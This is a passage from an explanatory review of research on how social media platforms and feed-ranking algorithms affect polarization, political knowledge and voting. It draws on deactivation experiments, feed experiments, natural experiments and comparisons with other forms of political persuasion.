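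The timing of the surveys may also have contributed. Piccardi and colleagues questioned people while they were scrolling and again the day after the experiment, whereas the Facebook researchers waited weeks. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge still found an effect, though a smaller one, in surveys weeks and months after the changes began, so the effect may not depend entirely on asking people immediately.

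Quattrociocchi's explanation fits Add News less well, because Add News reduced polarization without removing anything. It may have made hostile posts a smaller share of the feed, or balanced news may itself reduce polarization, as Levy's result suggests.

Gauthier and colleagues found the reverse on X, where opinions on issues changed but feelings about the parties did not. A feed's political slant may mainly affect what people think about issues, while its hostility affects how they feel about opponents. None of these experiments varied slant and hostility separately within the same feeds, which would be necessary to test this explanation.

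## What do studies of whole platforms show?

Some researchers study what happens when people leave a platform, or when a platform spreads to a new region or goes offline. These studies measure the combined effect of everything on the platform, so they can't isolate the algorithm's share.

Studies of whole platforms can still put a rough limit on the algorithm's effect. If leaving Facebook for a month barely changes people's opinions, the algorithm probably didn't change them much in that month either. But this assumes that other parts of the platform don't offset the algorithm's effect. Suppose Facebook's ranking widens the thermometer gap by 2 degrees, while contact with old friends who vote differently narrows it by 1.5. Leaving Facebook would then narrow the gap by only 0.5 degrees, a quarter of the ranking's own effect.

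### Paying Americans to leave Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving reduced polarization on policy issues by 0.10 standard deviations and affective polarization by 0.06, though the second effect was not statistically significant. The experiment had 2,897 participants, too few to measure effects of this size precisely.

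The 2020 project with Meta included a much larger version, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) describe in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 19,857 were in the main sample, and a parallel experiment had 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Both groups therefore experienced quitting, and comparing them measures the effect of staying off for the other five weeks.

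Some people in the six-week group logged in anyway, but the share using the platform on a given day was about 83% lower than in the control group. The researchers scaled up their results to estimate the effect of quitting completely. For example, if an 83% drop in use came with a change of 0.025 s.d., they would report 0.025 / 0.83, or 0.03 s.d. Their figures are therefore about a fifth larger than the intention-to-treat effects.

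People who left Facebook reported getting political information almost as often as the control group, about 25 times a week compared with 26. They spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, which replaced roughly a quarter of the 43 minutes that the control group spent in the Facebook app.

Leaving either platform reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.03 s.d., but neither result was significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. The 95% interval for Facebook runs from a fall of 0.062 s.d. to almost zero. Allcott and colleagues cite a long-term growth rate in American affective polarization of 0.021 s.d. a year, so the largest fall in that range would undo about three years' growth.

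If nothing else on Facebook offset the algorithm, its effect on people's feelings about the parties over those five weeks was probably no more than about 0.06 standard deviations, and could easily have been half that or less. This fits the null results from the feed experiments.

Issue polarization did not change significantly either, and the experiment ruled out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations. This conflicts with the 2018 result. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people see so much political information during a presidential campaign that Facebook matters less than in a midterm year. They also asked about different issues in 2020.

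The effects on knowledge were clearer. People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. For instance, they were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were also less likely to believe three false claims, including one that the election involved millions of fraudulent ballots. So Facebook may spread both news and misinformation, but the overall improvement in rejecting misinformation (0.042 standard deviations) was not significant after adjustment. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites survey evidence from 2016 of no clear relation between Facebook use and false political beliefs.

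Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.090 among those who left Instagram, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. The experiment found no significant change in turnout and ruled out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that people's mood improved slightly, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

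### Did leaving Facebook cost Trump votes?

The most striking estimate was for how people said they had voted. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1, and anything else, including not voting, as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.046). The same drop would result if 13 in every 1,000 participants switched from Trump to Biden, or if 26 in every 1,000 stayed home instead of voting for Trump. The paper gives these figures as percentages of Trump voters, but the score is an average over all participants. In the sample, the estimate equals a change of 1.16 percentage points in the two candidates' shares of the vote, enough to matter in a close state.

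The result has a p-value of 0.015, which would pass the usual significance test if it were the only outcome tested. But there were 16 main outcomes across the two platforms. If they were unrelated, the chance of at least one result this strong by luck would be about one in five.

The team had therefore committed to using Q-values, which limit the share of false alarms among results called significant. Its threshold was 0.05, or about one false alarm in twenty such results. The vote result had a Q-value of 0.076, so it narrowly missed the threshold. Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) still put it in the headline, but qualified it by saying that people "may have been" less likely to vote for Trump.

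Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. About 20% of the control group reported a different vote from the one they had planned, so some people's votes were not fixed. Several other estimates were also unfavorable to Trump, although none was statistically significant. People who left Facebook were slightly more likely to complete the final survey, but the vote estimate did not reach zero even under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out.

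The main reason to doubt the estimated effect on votes is that opinions of Trump hardly changed. His favourability fell by only 0.013 s.d. Based on the relationship between favourability and voting in the control group, that should have lowered the vote score by about 0.008, but the estimated drop was more than three times as large. There may be an effect on votes, but it is probably smaller than estimated.

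Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and decreased it among strong Republicans, although the decrease was not statistically significant. We would see this pattern if both groups moved towards Democratic positions, and the overall null result on issue polarization does not rule out such a shift.

### Does leaving Facebook have the same effect in other countries?

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook for a week became colder towards other ethnic groups, the opposite of what Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) had predicted in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*. They asked a random half of their participants to leave in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when people talk more about the war and ethnic divisions become more prominent. An index of regard for other ethnic groups fell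 by 0.24 standard deviations among those who left.

The researchers suggest that people who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends, who in many towns all share their ethnicity. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they encountered people from other ethnic groups. Census data support this idea, since the effect appeared in more ethnically uniform towns but not in mixed ones. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison.

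The estimate is also very imprecise. Only 353 people finished the study, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.45 s.d. The two groups started almost equal in size, but 194 people finished in the group that stayed on Facebook and only 159 in the group that left. If people with warmer feelings towards other groups were more likely to drop out when told to leave Facebook, that could produce some of the effect. Asimovic and colleagues found no sign of this in the characteristics they measured.

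Three of the researchers then repeated the experiment in Cyprus, another ethnically divided country, and found no significant overall effect (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023, *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*). The difference between uniform and mixed social circles reappeared, but only among the 2021 participants. Offline contact is still a plausible explanation, but the average effect in Bosnia may not apply elsewhere.

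During the 2022 French presidential election, a larger study by Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, assigned half of 2,246 Facebook users to leave the platform until the day after the second round, in return for €80. Leaving did not significantly change people's feelings about parties, ideological groups or citizens with African and Maghrebi immigrant backgrounds. The results were roughly 7 to 17 times more probable if leaving had no effect than under the alternative the researchers tested, a ratio called the Bayes factor.

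In the French study, many of the people assigned to leave Facebook may have kept using it. Midway through the experiment, only a little over a third of that group said they had not looked at their feed at all. Some may have misread the question, since the survey company checked accounts and sent reminders. If many people did keep using Facebook, the study understates the effect of leaving.

| Facebook experiment | Participants | Time away | Effect on polarization or hostility | Effect on news knowledge |
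|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | 2,897 | About a month | Issue polarization −0.10 s.d.; affective −0.06 (not significant) | −0.19 s.d. |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 353 finished | 1 week | Regard for other ethnic groups −0.24 s.d. | −0.27 s.d. |
| United States, 2020 | 19,857 | 5 weeks longer than controls | Affective −0.03 s.d. (not significant); issue close to zero | −0.10 s.d. |
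| France, 2022 | 2,246 | About 3 weeks | Close to zero | −0.07 s.d. (political news) |

The largest effects in the table come from the smallest study, whose significant estimates are the most likely to be exaggerated.

Arceneaux and colleagues pooled their results with those of earlier experiments. On average, leaving Facebook reduced political knowledge by 0.09 s.d., improved well-being by 0.05 s.d. and had no effect on polarization. The loss of knowledge is the most consistent finding. The average for polarization is harder to interpret because it combines feelings about parties with feelings about ethnic groups. It could be zero if leaving Facebook reduces hostility in one country and increases it in another.

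### Can a platform change people without a ranking algorithm?

WhatsApp is a useful comparison because no recommender ranks what people see there, and most of it comes from their chats and groups. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* describes experiments in Brazil, India and South Africa in the four weeks before elections. The researchers paid some participants to use WhatsApp for no more than 10 minutes a day, and others to avoid its photos, videos and other media. Ventura (2025), one of the researchers, said in a talk that 2,426 people had enrolled.

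Both groups saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but also less real news. Their political attitudes did not change. An experiment before Brazil's 2022 presidential election had similar results, according to CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*, a page from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. People who avoided WhatsApp media remembered seeing fewer false rumours but were no better at judging what was true and no less polarized.

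These results closely resemble those of the Facebook feed experiments, which suggests that short experiments may find little for reasons unrelated to ranking.

Adding political content can have more effect than removing it. In *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, Carney (2023) randomly invited people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Those who joined became better at telling true news from false, and their preferences moved towards the party that ran the group. No algorithm chose what they read, so similar effects on Facebook or X would not necessarily come from ranking.

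### What happens when a platform arrives or goes down?

Deactivation experiments last for weeks and affect scattered individuals. Economists study longer periods and whole communities using natural experiments, in which an event unrelated to politics gives some places more access to a platform than others.

In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found such an event in Twitter's early history. In March 2007, Twitter advertised at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. The campaign quadrupled the platform's growth rate, the researchers write in a VoxEU article. People who joined at the festival kept using Twitter when they went home, and because a social network is more useful when your friends are on it, their counties gained more users in the following years. The researchers used this head start to estimate how Twitter affected later elections.

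"The Effect of Social Media on Elections: Evidence from the United States" found that Trump won a smaller share of the vote in 2016 and 2020 because of Twitter, but that the platform made little difference to congressional races or to earlier contests for president. Its analysis of surveys and millions of tweets suggests that Twitter's relatively liberal content persuaded moderate voters to oppose Trump.

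The weak point is the assumption that counties with a head start on Twitter would otherwise have voted like the rest. Trump might have been unpopular anyway in counties that send many people to a technology and music festival. Fujiwara and colleagues found that the head start was unrelated to election results from before Twitter existed, which makes a long-standing political difference unlikely. But voters in these counties could still have reacted differently to Trump in particular, and earlier elections wouldn't show that.

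If the finding is right, Twitter's overall influence in 2016 and 2020 was the opposite of what Gauthier and colleagues found for X's algorithm in 2023. The two results are compatible because a platform can move its users to the left overall even if its ranking leaves them somewhat further right than a chronological feed would. Twitter did not introduce its ranked timeline until 2016, so most of the influence that had built up by that year's election came from a chronological feed. Even in 2023, liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both of X's feeds.

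In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar towns. Heavy-use towns might simply react more strongly to the news, so the researchers looked at periods when Facebook or the internet went down.

Suppose a surge of hostile posts raises attacks from 2 to 6 per thousand towns with heavy Facebook use, and from 2 to 3 per thousand towns with light use. If Facebook is down during a similar surge, attacks rise from 2 to 3 per thousand in both groups. The heavy-use towns are the same in both surges, so their stronger reaction to the first probably depended on Facebook.

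The data followed this pattern, and the link between posts and attacks disappeared during outages. Posts unrelated to refugees had no such link. Major outages are rare, though, so the test depends on a few unusual days. An internet outage also cuts off news sites and other apps. And the study measured crimes, which a few people can commit, so Facebook might have helped people who already hated refugees to encourage one another without changing anyone's opinion.

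Facebook does not seem to have had the same effect everywhere. The GDELT Project's *When Facebook Is the Internet* summarizes a study of Myanmar, where most people go online by phone, especially through the Facebook app. The study used mobile coverage to estimate who could use Facebook. Despite evidence of a hate campaign on the platform, it found no general link between access and ethnic conflict, with the Rohingya crisis as a possible exception. But mobile coverage is a rough measure of Facebook use, so the study could have missed a real effect.

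*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, is the broadest study of this kind. They compared regions in 116 countries that got fast mobile internet at different times. Approval of the government fell as coverage grew, but only in countries that did not censor the internet. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them.

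Phone companies choose where to build first, and they may prefer areas whose economies and politics are already changing. The researchers therefore also used the frequency of lightning strikes, which damage equipment and slow construction, to isolate differences in coverage that companies did not choose. A larger problem for our question is that 3G brings the whole internet, including news sites and messaging apps, so the study can't separate the effect of recommendation algorithms from the rest. People may also have had good reason to lose confidence in government, since the study found that 3G helped them learn about actual corruption.

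### Do long-term trends fit the theory?

Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro combined eight measures of polarization in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017). They found a larger increase among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who were much more likely to be online. If social media were the main cause of American polarization, the increase should have been largest among the people who use social media most.

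*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* covers twelve wealthy countries over four decades. Affective polarization rose most in the United States and fell in six of the countries, although people in all twelve had adopted the internet and social media. Something specific to the United States, such as its party system or cable news, probably explains much of the American increase.

These comparisons are good evidence that social media is not the main cause, but weaker evidence on whether it contributed. An older person who never opens Facebook may still watch television hosts and vote for politicians who get their arguments from it. Older users may also be more affected by Facebook than younger ones. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization somewhat more among users above the median age. Low use among older people could therefore hide a relatively large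 effect on those who use it.

### Why do reviews sound more worried than the experiments?

The largest review of this research, by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), covered almost 500 studies from around the world. They summarize it in IDR, an Indian online magazine. They found links between social media use and greater political engagement, but also greater polarization, populism and distrust of institutions. They gave more weight to studies that could establish causes, but Ventura points out that most of the evidence is correlational.

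Correlations can mislead because people choose how much to use social media. Someone who is angry about politics may spend more time arguing on Facebook, which would link use to polarization even if Facebook had no effect. The World Happiness Report (2026), for example, reports that heavier users in Europe have less trust in their neighbours, the police and the EU. Social media may reduce trust, but distrustful people may also spend more time online.

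The deactivation experiments avoid this problem. They support the link the review reported with political engagement, since people who left Facebook in 2020 participated less, but they give much weaker support to the link with polarization. Because the experiments lasted only weeks, a slow effect could still account for part of the correlation.

Most of the research also comes from the United States and Western Europe, which may give a distorted picture. According to *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025), most social media use in most countries has little to do with politics, and Americans consider social media far more damaging to democracy than people in the other countries surveyed do. In *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to pay more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to reduce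 their social media use for two weeks. They will measure news knowledge, exposure to hostility, feelings about other groups and well-being, and test whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy.

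## How large are these effects beside other kinds of persuasion?

The experiments described so far report their results in standard deviations, thermometer degrees, percentage points and years of polarization. Converting these to common units lets us compare the effects with each other and with those of older kinds of persuasion, such as campaign advertising, canvassing and television news. The effects of feeds are small, but so are those of most political persuasion.

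### From standard deviations to percentage points

For a yes/no question, the standard deviation depends only on how evenly people split. If a share p of the population says yes, the formula is

s.d. = √(p × (1 − p))

When half the population says yes, the standard deviation (s.d.) is 50 percentage points, so a shift of 0.12 s.d. is 0.12 × 50, or 6 points, and raises support from 50% to 56%. When a fifth says yes, the s.d. is 40 points and the same shift adds about 5 points. For a view that only 2% hold, it adds less than 2 points, but that would nearly double the number of people who hold it.

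Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of 0.12 s.d. when they switched X's algorithm on. One of their questions shows how standard deviations convert to percentage points. The share of people who considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable was 5.5 points higher in the group that switched, or about 0.14 s.d. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.08 s.d., or between 3 and 4 points.

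These are averages for people who use the platform. Nyhan and colleagues estimate that Twitter reaches 23% of the American public. If the algorithm moved every user by 6 points and affected nobody else, national opinion would move by about 1.4 points. Even that figure holds only if the algorithm had already moved its regular users as far as it moved the people who switched to it, which the experiment could not test.

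Differences between groups of people also give a sense of scale. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, college graduates scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than other participants on political knowledge. Removing reshares from Facebook lowered news knowledge by 0.07 standard deviations, about a tenth of that gap.

### The feed experiments side by side

The table shows the main results in standard deviations, with 95% margins of error. A positive number means more polarization, more hostility or more conservative views, depending on the outcome.

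| Study | Change to the feed | Duration | Outcome | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues (Facebook) | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | Affective polarization | Not significant | About 0.03 |
| Guess and colleagues (Facebook) | Reshares removed | 3 months | Affective polarization | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Nyhan and colleagues (Facebook) | Like-minded sources demoted | 3 months | Affective polarization | Not significant | About 0.03 |
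| Gauthier and colleagues (X) | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gauthier and colleagues (X) | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gauthier and colleagues (X) | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Party identity and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Piccardi and colleagues (X) | Hostile posts moved down | 1 week | Coldness towards the other party | −0.08 | 0.08 |
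| Piccardi and colleagues (X) | Hostile posts added | 1 week | Coldness towards the other party | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Stray and colleagues (three platforms) | Five new rankings, pooled | Up to 4 months | Thermometer gap | −0.04 | 0.04 |

The figures for Piccardi and colleagues are approximate. Stray and colleagues reported an s.d. of 35 degrees for the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. If those feelings vary equally and independently, the s.d. for each party is about 25 degrees, so the figures in the table are the shifts of 2.1 and 2.5 degrees divided by 25.

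The largest estimate is for opinions on current issues. No effect on feelings about the parties exceeds 0.1 standard deviations, and the two largest come from the shortest experiment.

### Is a two-degree shift really "three years" of polarization?

Chenyan Jia told Scientific American that the effect of reordering hostile posts was "comparable to three years of historical change". Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.1-degree warming with 3 years and the 2.5-degree cooling with 3.6 years. This implies that polarization normally grows by about 0.7 degrees a year. Stray and colleagues use a slightly lower rate of 0.6 degrees a year.

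The arithmetic behind the conversion is sound, and the conversion helps readers judge whether 2 degrees is a lot. At 0.6 degrees a year, growth over forty years is 24 degrees, so a 2-degree change would undo about a twelfth of it.

But "three years" makes the effect sound much larger and more certain than it is. The 95% interval for the warming runs from under three months to almost six years of growth. The figure also depends on which years we count. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) reports that partisan animosity rose by 7% between the 2016 and 2020 elections. If that means 7 degrees on the thermometer, a 2.1-degree change equals little more than a year of growth at that pace.

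The historical rise in polarization built up over decades, whereas Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after a one-week experiment. Their result doesn't show that the change lasts, though the headline also suggests it does. Nor can we multiply the result by the number of weeks. If each week of calmer feeds removed three years of polarization, the whole forty-year rise would be gone in about 13 weeks. Stray and colleagues ran some of their rankings for more than 13 weeks before the final survey and found a smaller effect.

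Finally, taking two degrees off people's hostility by changing their feeds does not show that feeds put those two degrees there.

### Political advertising

Campaigns spend heavily on persuasion, so their results are a useful benchmark. The 2020 project with Meta tested the effect of political ads by removing them from some people's feeds for the six weeks before the election. It had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram.

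According to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, the average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, nearly three times the 8.4 that the average American saw on television before the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any main outcome. The experiment ruled out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on affective polarization, issue polarization and political knowledge, and larger than 0.024 on opinions of Trump.

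One likely reason is that most of the ads weren't meant to change anyone's mind. About 46% of the presidential ads that the Facebook control group saw asked for donations, and only 26% were meant to persuade. The parties also showed their ads mainly to their own supporters.

Small effects can still be worth paying for. The researchers estimated how much the Facebook ads helped each person's own party, counting a new vote as 1 and a switch from the opponent as 2. The ads gained an estimated 0.020 votes per person (95% interval −0.002 to 0.042) and cost about $1.39 per person. That is about 14 votes per $1,000, with an interval from slightly below zero to 30. An earlier study of television advertising found about six votes per $1,000. Facebook ads may therefore have been better value than television ads, even though an experiment with tens of thousands of people could not detect their effect.

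The paper lists five other experiments with online ads, from the United States, Mexico and Germany, but their results are inconclusive. None of the estimates is as large as twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Canvassing and television news

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail, with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in a general election.

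They found some exceptions. Contact long before election day could persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect then faded. Contact also worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

This makes the null results from Facebook less surprising, since even a doorstep conversation usually changes few votes so late in a presidential campaign. It is also a reason to suspect that the effect on X, measured more than a year before an election, would fade.

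Television news is a closer comparison than canvassing because people watch it for years. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied the arrival of Fox News, a conservative cable channel. Cable companies had added the channel in about a fifth of American towns by 2000, and their choice of towns seemed largely unrelated to local politics once the researchers accounted for the towns' other characteristics. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in similar towns without the channel.

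That is an average over everyone who voted, including people who never watched. If the channel's arrival led a tenth of a town's voters to watch it and raised the Republican share by 0.5 points overall, the effect on viewers would be about 5 points. That is close to the shifts on individual questions in the X experiment, but this shift is in votes, which are harder to change than opinions on a news story.

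Fox News's effect of less than a percentage point could have decided the 2000 election, which came down to a few hundred votes in Florida. A small average effect from a feed could also decide a close election, but only if it pushed people in one direction.

### Methods designed to reduce hostility

Psychologists and political scientists have tested many ways to make partisans dislike each other less, such as correcting false beliefs about the other party or encouraging conversations with its supporters. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled results for 77 such treatments from 25 studies. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, more than twice the effect Piccardi and colleagues found and more than three times the pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

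Dartmouth reports that 75% of the treatment effect was gone after a week and almost all of it after two. That would leave about 1.4 of a typical treatment's 5.4 points after one week, roughly the same effect as the new rankings had while they were still running.

Holliday and colleagues then tried to strengthen the treatments. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments at once. In another, with more than 5,000 people, they later repeated a treatment as a "booster shot". Neither approach made the effects significantly larger or longer-lasting.

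Stray and colleagues argue that their smaller effect is more useful because a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it on. They also say that users usually take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm, so the experiment probably measured the effect after users had adjusted. These are reasonable arguments for changing feeds instead of showing people a one-off video or message. But the booster experiment gives reason to doubt that small effects add up over time. A better ranking might keep hostility a degree or two lower while it is in use but not reduce it further, and the benefit might fade if the platform switched back.

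### Why do simulated platforms produce much larger shifts?

Some experiments report effects many times larger than any in the table. In the best known, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters a mock search engine that ranked pages favouring one candidate higher. *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015) reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

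In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) later extended the idea to several platforms. They asked 536 Americans to choose between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the main candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2019 election. (This is a different Epstein from the one whose team studied values on X.) Participants used imitations of Google, X and the voice assistant Alexa, in random order. For 365 of them, all three platforms favoured the same candidate. Compared with the start, the number of these participants choosing that candidate was 42.4% higher after one platform, 56.5% higher after two and 66.7% higher after three.

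These are percentage increases in the number of supporters, not percentage points. If 100 of 200 people chose the favoured candidate at the start, a 66.7% increase would bring the total to 167, raising support from 50% to about 83%, or 33 percentage points. On the study's 11-point scale of voting preference, the average shift after three platforms was 2.27 points, or about 0.84 standard deviations. This is seven times the effect of X's algorithm on political opinions.

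The results differ mainly because the participants started with almost no opinions. The researchers excluded anyone who knew a lot about Australian politics or who rated their familiarity with either candidate above 3 out of 10. Average familiarity was barely above 1, the lowest possible score. An American who has spent years hearing about Trump has far more reasons to resist one more article or post. Epstein and Robertson themselves found a much smaller shift when they tested real voters during India's 2014 election, which supports this explanation.

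Participants also had no competing information. Apart from short, balanced descriptions at the start, nearly everything they learned about the candidates came from the experimenters, and every platform was biased in the same direction. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side, friends and journalists.

The researchers measured voting preferences immediately after each platform, but real voters have days or weeks to forget what they read or to hear something different. Participants also answered the same eight questions four times in one sitting, so some may have guessed what the study was about.

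The imitation of X showed everyone the same 29 neutral posts and added one "alert" from the platform itself, saying that the favoured candidate's opponent had spent taxpayers' money on a lavish holiday in Mexico, so it did not really test a feed algorithm. A damaging story with the platform's apparent endorsement is very different from a ranking that shows people two or three extra conservative posts in every hundred. The results are consistent with the story causing the effect, since opinions of the favoured candidate barely changed while the overall impression of the opponent fell from 7.2 to 4.3 out of 10.

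These studies show that one-sided information can strongly influence people who know nothing else about a choice. That may apply to some real decisions, such as a vote for an obscure local office or on a technical ballot measure, where Kalla and Broockman also found that persuasion works better. But the results are not a good guide to how much a feed can change people's views of presidential candidates or parties they have known for years.

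## What do the experiments leave out?

The 2020 Facebook experiments with chronological feeds, reshares and like-minded sources each included about 23,000 people, roughly one in 10,000 of the platform's American adult accounts. Everyone else kept the normal feed, so the participants' friends wrote the same posts as before, and politicians competed for the same audience. The experiments therefore measure what happens when one person's feed changes. Many fears about algorithms concern what happens when everyone's feed changes and people start to post differently as a result.

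### Why changing one feed differs from changing them all

Suppose the thermometer gap between the parties widens by 1 degree for every extra 10 percentage points of angry posts in people's feeds. Before a platform introduces engagement ranking, 10% of posts are angry. The ranking shows angry posts to more people, so people gradually write more of them, until 30% of all posts are angry. A chronological feed now contains 30% angry posts and a ranked feed 35%.

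Moving one user to the chronological feed cuts the share of angry posts in that user's feed from 35% to 30% and narrows the gap by 0.5 degrees. The Facebook experiments would probably have missed an effect that small. If the platform dropped the ranking for everyone and people went back to their old posting habits, the share would fall to 10% and the gap would narrow by 2.5 degrees.

The platform-wide effect can also be smaller than the effect in an experiment. Suppose a new ranking moves angry posts down and cuts their share of one user's feed from 35% to 15%, which narrows the gap by 2 degrees. Once everyone has this ranking, people who want attention learn to word their attacks so that the software doesn't detect them. The share rises back to 25%, and half of the benefit disappears.

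Competition for attention can mislead experimenters in a similar way. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) examines tests in which a platform applies a new algorithm to only some creators' posts. If the algorithm scores those posts higher, they take views from everyone else's. For example, if two creators have 50 views each, applying the algorithm to only one might give that creator 70 and the other 30, which makes the algorithm look very effective. If the platform then applied it to both, each would have 50 again.

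Users also affect one another. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) gives an example from LinkedIn, where someone with a better feed likes and shares more posts, which changes what their connections see. If those connections are in the control group, the control group is no longer unaffected by the better feed. This problem was probably negligible on Facebook because there was only one participant per 10,000 accounts, but for the same reason the experiments provide almost no evidence about such spillovers.

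The angry-post figures are invented, and either pattern could be closer to the truth. Nobody has measured the platform-wide effect, but that is not evidence that it is large. Arguing for a large effect requires evidence that people adapt to the ranking, or that the experiments miss most of the harm for some other reason.

### Do people post what the ranking rewards?

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that engagement ranking is a "selection environment" in which people learn which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. This could happen even if the ranking barely persuades individual readers.

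The best-known example is Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed, which the company said would promote "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents about the change. Facebook measured success with a points system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how close the people were. Without the multipliers, a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post with 10 likes and 10 long, furious comments would earn 310.

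Publishers and political parties complained to Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

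These first-hand accounts are valuable, but the people giving them had reasons to blame Facebook. The change had reduced BuzzFeed's traffic, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame the algorithm. The Polish evidence is also mixed, according to a *Washington Post* report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). Dominik Batorski, founder of a social media analytics firm, analysed the parties' posts and found that negative ones were more likely to spread widely after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happens elsewhere.

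American politicians have a similar incentive to attack. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets engaging with them constructively, although the wider public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. Some of this incentive would exist even on a chronological feed, because likes come from users. Political events also matter. Democrats account for most of the rise in angry tweets from Congress, according to PsyPost's *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds*, and the researcher behind the finding links it to the politics of the past decade. Both parties use the same platform, so its ranking alone can't explain the difference.

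### Can a small group of users change everyone's ranking?

Readers also shape one another's feeds through what they click and like. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site to study this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Each click on an article added 1 to its popularity, and a like or share after the click added a bonus. The next visitor saw the most popular articles at the top of the list.

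Suppose article A gets 10 clicks and 5 likes, and article B gets 12 clicks and 4 likes. B leads by 12 to 10 with no bonus, but a bonus of 100 per like puts A ahead by 510 to 412. The bonus gives more influence to people who like and share a lot, who tended to have strong views in a first experiment with 432 Americans. People with strong views liked or shared nearly half of the articles they clicked, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists.

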